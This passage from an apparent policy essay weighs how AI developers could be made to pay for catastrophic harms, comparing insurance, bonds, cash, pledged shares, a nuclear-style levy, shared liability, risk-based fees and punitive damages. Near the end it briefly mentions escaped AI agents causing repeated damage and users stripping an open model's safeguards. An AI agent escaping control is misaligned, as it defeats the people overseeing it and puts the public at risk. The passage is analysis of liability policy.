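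OpenAI appears to have modest cover too. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a newspaper report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. The newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar legal claims OpenAI might face. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker OpenAI used, said the insurance industry lacked "enough capacity" for companies that build models.

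The same report said that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money. OpenAI's job notice for a *Head of Insurance and Risk Management* also includes evaluating captive insurance among the duties. A captive would add to the total only if it bought reinsurance from outsiders.

More premium income or better data would enlarge this market, but probably not enough. Allen cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, which found that generative AI clearly fails three of nine standard conditions for an insurable risk. Two of the failures are due to the lack of data on how often losses happen and insurers' inability to see what their customers are doing, both of which could improve with time. The third is due to the size of the largest possible loss, which more data would not reduce.

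### Guarantees compared with harms

The table compares these sums with three sizes of disaster. Each percentage is the share of the harm that the sum would cover.

| Source of money | Amount | $1 billion harm | $10 billion harm | $1 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC's policy for an AI agent | $50 million | 5% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| OpenAI's reported insurance, at most | $300 million | 30% | 3% | 0.03% |
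| Reti and Weil's first catastrophe bonds, at most | $500 million | 50% | 5% | 0.05% |
| The policy that Trout would make compulsory | $2 billion | All | 20% | 0.2% |
| The nuclear industry's two layers of cover | $13.5 billion | All | All | 1.4% |
| OpenAI's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | All | All | 1% |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | All | All | 1.7% |
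| Anthropic's cash before it sold shares to the public | $131 billion | All | All | 13% |
| OpenAI's latest target valuation | $1.25 trillion | All | All | All |
| Anthropic's value when it sold shares to the public | $1.5 trillion | All | All | All |

*Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the quarterly revenues and OpenAI's valuation. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives Anthropic's valuation, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the cash figure.

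Neither company could pay for a $1 trillion disaster, even though the figures in the last two rows look large enough. A company's value is what investors think its future profits are worth, and a disaster on that scale would destroy most of those profits. A developer can't pay out all its revenue either, because most of it has to go to staff and computing power.

For harms up to about $10 billion, though, the argument that outside guarantees are needed because developers could not pay is weaker. These two developers probably have more money available for such a loss than any insurer would offer them. The developer in the earlier examples was worth $10 billion and was judgment-proof against a $100 billion disaster, but one the size of Anthropic is judgment-proof only against a considerably larger disaster.

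### Cash instead of a surety

Anthropic could easily put up $1 billion itself. Mowshowitz says it had $131 billion on hand in October, and the share sale and a private placement have since raised another $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes.

Cash might also be cheaper than a surety, which might charge $10 million to $50 million a year to guarantee $1 billion. A company with $131 billion waiting to be spent probably keeps much of it in safe assets that earn about the same as a trustee's account, so handing over $1 billion of those assets would cost it almost nothing until it needed the money. Tying up the same sum cost the developer in the earlier example $110 million a year because it could have earned 15 percent on the money elsewhere.

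A cash bond may not stay cheap for Anthropic, because it has also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, six times the cash it had in October. A bond would probably already be more expensive for OpenAI. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, although the two companies' accounts aren't fully comparable.

A rich developer therefore doesn't need a surety for a $1 billion bond. Going without one also sacrifices little useful scrutiny, since a surety that expects the developer to repay it in full has little reason to inspect the developer's work. A regulator could let the developer choose between cash and a surety, as long as an outside laboratory tests the claim either way.

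The answer changes if the regulator wants ten bonds for ten claims, or a $10 billion bond for each new model. A developer would then have to choose between funding the deposits and building data centers, so it would look to pledge something it doesn't need for anything else, most obviously its own shares.

### Why shares are poor collateral for a disaster

To pledge shares, a developer could issue $10 billion worth of new ones to a trustee, who would sell them if the bond fell due. No money leaves the company. But a disaster that made the bond fall due would also scare away customers, bring lawsuits and perhaps lead the government to stop the developer from releasing models, so the price would collapse just as the trustee tried to sell. Lenders call this wrong-way risk. To guarantee a given sum after the fall, the developer has to pledge

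value of shares = guarantee / (1 − fall in price).

To guarantee $10 billion with its own shares, a developer must pledge $25 billion of them if the price might fall 60 percent, and $100 billion if it might fall 90 percent. It would have to pledge even more because the trustee would push the price down further by selling so many shares quickly. Shares in another AI company would be little better, because investors would probably sell those as well.

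The share price can move a lot even without a disaster. Anthropic's shares went from about $82 to above $110 in a week around the start of December. A fall back to $82 would leave a bond fully covered by shares at the higher price short by about a quarter, and the developer would have to make up the difference.

Shares are reasonable collateral for a bond on a narrow safety claim, but close to useless for compensating the victims of a catastrophe. If a laboratory finds that a safeguard blocks 97 percent of attacks instead of the claimed 99, and nobody has been hurt, the share price will probably fall only a little and the trustee can collect nearly the full sum. The existing owners bear the penalty, because each now holds a smaller part of the company. After a disaster that ruins the company, the shares would be almost worthless.

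### The nuclear model

Several writers start with the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 US law on nuclear accidents, when they consider harms that no guarantee could cover. Private insurance pays roughly the first $500 million, and a levy on all reactor operators adds about $13 billion. The operators owe the levy only after an accident, up to a fixed amount per reactor, so nobody has to set aside $13 billion in advance. They owe nothing beyond the levy, and Congress decides what else the victims receive.

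The AI industry could afford a levy of the same size. Split equally among five developers, $13 billion is $2.6 billion each, less than a sixth of Anthropic's quarterly revenue. Allen recommends that Congress prepare a layered scheme of this kind for AI, introduce it in stages, and build a national database of AI incidents, without which nobody could price the lower layers.

The main weakness of the nuclear model is the cap on what operators pay. Suppose a disaster costs $1 trillion. The five developers and their insurers would pay $13.5 billion between them, and taxpayers or victims would bear the other $986.5 billion. The developer that caused the disaster might lose little more than its rivals. Albert Lin rejected the model for nanotechnology because it shifts costs in this way.

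The cap made some sense in 1957, when the government wanted companies to build plants they might not otherwise have built. AI developers are already building as fast as they can, so a legislature has much less reason to offer them a cap. It could copy the levy without the cap.

### Making rivals pay the remainder

Friedman's plan for shared residual liability, published on the Oxford Law Blogs, has no such cap for the developer at fault. If a disaster cost $400 billion and that developer could raise only $200 billion, four rivals with equal shares would each pay $50 billion to cover the rest.

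This preserves the incentive for the developer best placed to prevent the accident and gives the other four a reason to watch that developer. The nuclear levy caps the amount each company could owe, but under Friedman's plan that amount grows with the size of the disaster, so rivals have the most to gain from preventing the largest disasters.

But the rivals may be short of money at the same time. A disaster at one AI company would reduce the value of the others, and they own shares in each other. Google and Microsoft were among seven companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in the November placement, according to EconoTimes, so both would lose money on those shares before they had to pay. The plan might therefore raise far less than the companies' combined value on the day before the accident.

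Monitoring a rival is also difficult. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about Anthropic's research to keep other developers from seeing it, and would be unlikely to show it to them voluntarily. Competition authorities may also object to five rivals discussing when each should release its next model. The developers could reduce both problems by hiring a neutral inspector to report to all of them, but they would then depend on the same few evaluators as everyone else.

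A careful developer could fairly complain that it might owe $50 billion for an accident it had no power to stop. The plan would be easier to defend if each developer could refuse to share liability with a rival that failed an inspection, and the law barred a rival without partners from releasing frontier models. But that would give the largest companies great power over who may compete with them, so a regulator would have to review their refusals.

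### Charging for the risk in advance

Trout has proposed that the government insure what private insurers can't. Developers would have to join, and each would pay a yearly fee based on the harm it was expected to cause:

fee = yearly chance of disaster × cost of the disaster.

For the earlier example of a $16 trillion disaster with a one in 10,000 chance each year, the developer would pay $1.6 billion a year. It would pay while still solvent, so it doesn't matter that it could never afford the disaster itself. Halving the risk would save it $800 million a year, enough in one year to make up for a delay of more than nine months to the earlier examples' model, which earns $1 billion a year.

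The difficulty is finding the probability, because there is no record of such disasters to learn it from. Trout would survey experts, including people who work for the developers, and pay them by a method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give it. An answer earns a higher score if it turns out to be more common than the experts predicted:

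score = ln(actual share / predicted share).

If 40 percent of experts say the risk is above one in 1,000, and the group had predicted that only 25 percent would, that answer scores ln(1.6), or about 0.47. Someone who gave the answer everyone expected would score less. Experts are also paid for predicting the others' answers well. Under certain assumptions about how people form beliefs, an expert does best by answering honestly if the others do too.

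The method rewards experts for honesty, but honest experts can all be wrong. It also assumes that they don't agree on their answers beforehand, and many of them would own shares in the companies whose fees they were setting. If they put the risk at one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the fee would rise from $1.6 billion to $16 billion a year, which is nearly Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Developers would lobby hard for a lower risk estimate, and nobody could prove that estimate wrong.

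The fees would not cover the cost of the disaster either, because at $1.6 billion a year they would take 625 years to reach $1 trillion. Taxpayers would pay most of it. Trout also proposes spending the money on safety research, with the government adding to what developers contribute to each project. The fee is effectively a tax on danger, and it could be worth having even if the experts' estimates were off by a factor of two or three, since developers now pay no such tax.

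### Punitive damages after a near miss

Weil would have courts estimate the risk, but only after something had gone wrong. The idea is to collect for a disaster that can't be compensated by adding its expected cost to the damages for a smaller accident with the same cause. In simplified form,

punitive damages = expected cost of the disaster / chance of the smaller accident.

A model might have a weakness with a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $16 trillion disaster and a 2 percent chance of causing a minor accident. The expected cost of the disaster is $160 million. Dividing that by 2 percent gives the punitive damages for the minor accident, $8 billion, which a rich developer could pay. Before releasing the model, the developer faces an expected loss of $160 million from these damages, so it has the same reason to fix the weakness as if it could be made to pay for the disaster.

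This works only for disasters that are likely to be preceded by smaller accidents. Escaped agents may do minor damage several times before one does something terrible, and the attack on Hugging Face is the sort of accident Weil has in mind. A disaster caused by a biological weapon might have no smaller accident before it, in which case no court would ever get to award damages.

A court would also have to estimate the harm from the disaster that didn't happen, which is at least as hard as setting Trout's fee. Two juries hearing the same evidence might differ by billions of dollars. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards would be constitutional if they exceeded nine times the ordinary damages. If the minor accident did $60 million of harm, that guideline would allow about $540 million, less than 7 percent of what the formula requires.

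A bond on a narrow claim can make a developer pay for some failures without a jury. The legislature sets the sum beforehand, so the developer knows what it stands to lose. But a bond covers only the failures written into it, while a court can respond to one that nobody foresaw. It makes sense to have both, with the bond covering the known dangers.

### Small developers and open models

Most other developers could not post a bond sized for Anthropic. For a company with $20 million in annual revenue, a $1 billion bond equals 50 years of revenue, and a surety would want collateral that the company doesn't have. Scaling the bond to revenue would let small companies compete, but their models can be as dangerous as a large company's. The fairest basis is probably the model's tested abilities. A small company would then post nothing for a harmless model but would need a wealthy partner for a dangerous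 one.

The plans that share losses differ in how they treat small developers. An equal levy could bankrupt them for another company's accident. A levy based on revenue would charge them very little, but the largest companies would then have a strong motive to keep newcomers out, because they would be guaranteeing companies that could contribute almost nothing in return. Trout's fee at least depends on how dangerous each developer's own models are, but a start-up that had to pay it before earning anything might never be able to launch.

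Open-weight developers, which publish a model's weights for anyone to download and change, can't recall or repair a model once people have copies. Users can train away its refusals or run it without any filter. A bond on a safeguard's block rate would be pointless, since the first user to remove the safeguard would make the claim false. The promise would also never end, which sureties try to avoid.

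Such a developer could still make a claim about what its model cannot do. Before release, a laboratory would retrain the model to bring out dangerous abilities, and the developer would forfeit a bond if anyone brought out greater ones within two years. A surety could price this promise because it has a test and an end date. Companies that run open models for customers could post separate bonds on the filters they add, but no bond would cover the copies that people run on their own machines.

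If an open model turned out to have dangerous abilities in the laboratory, its developer probably could not find a surety at any price. A law requiring a bond would then effectively ban publishing the model's weights. There may be good reasons for such a ban, but a legislature should debate it openly rather than leave the decision to sureties.
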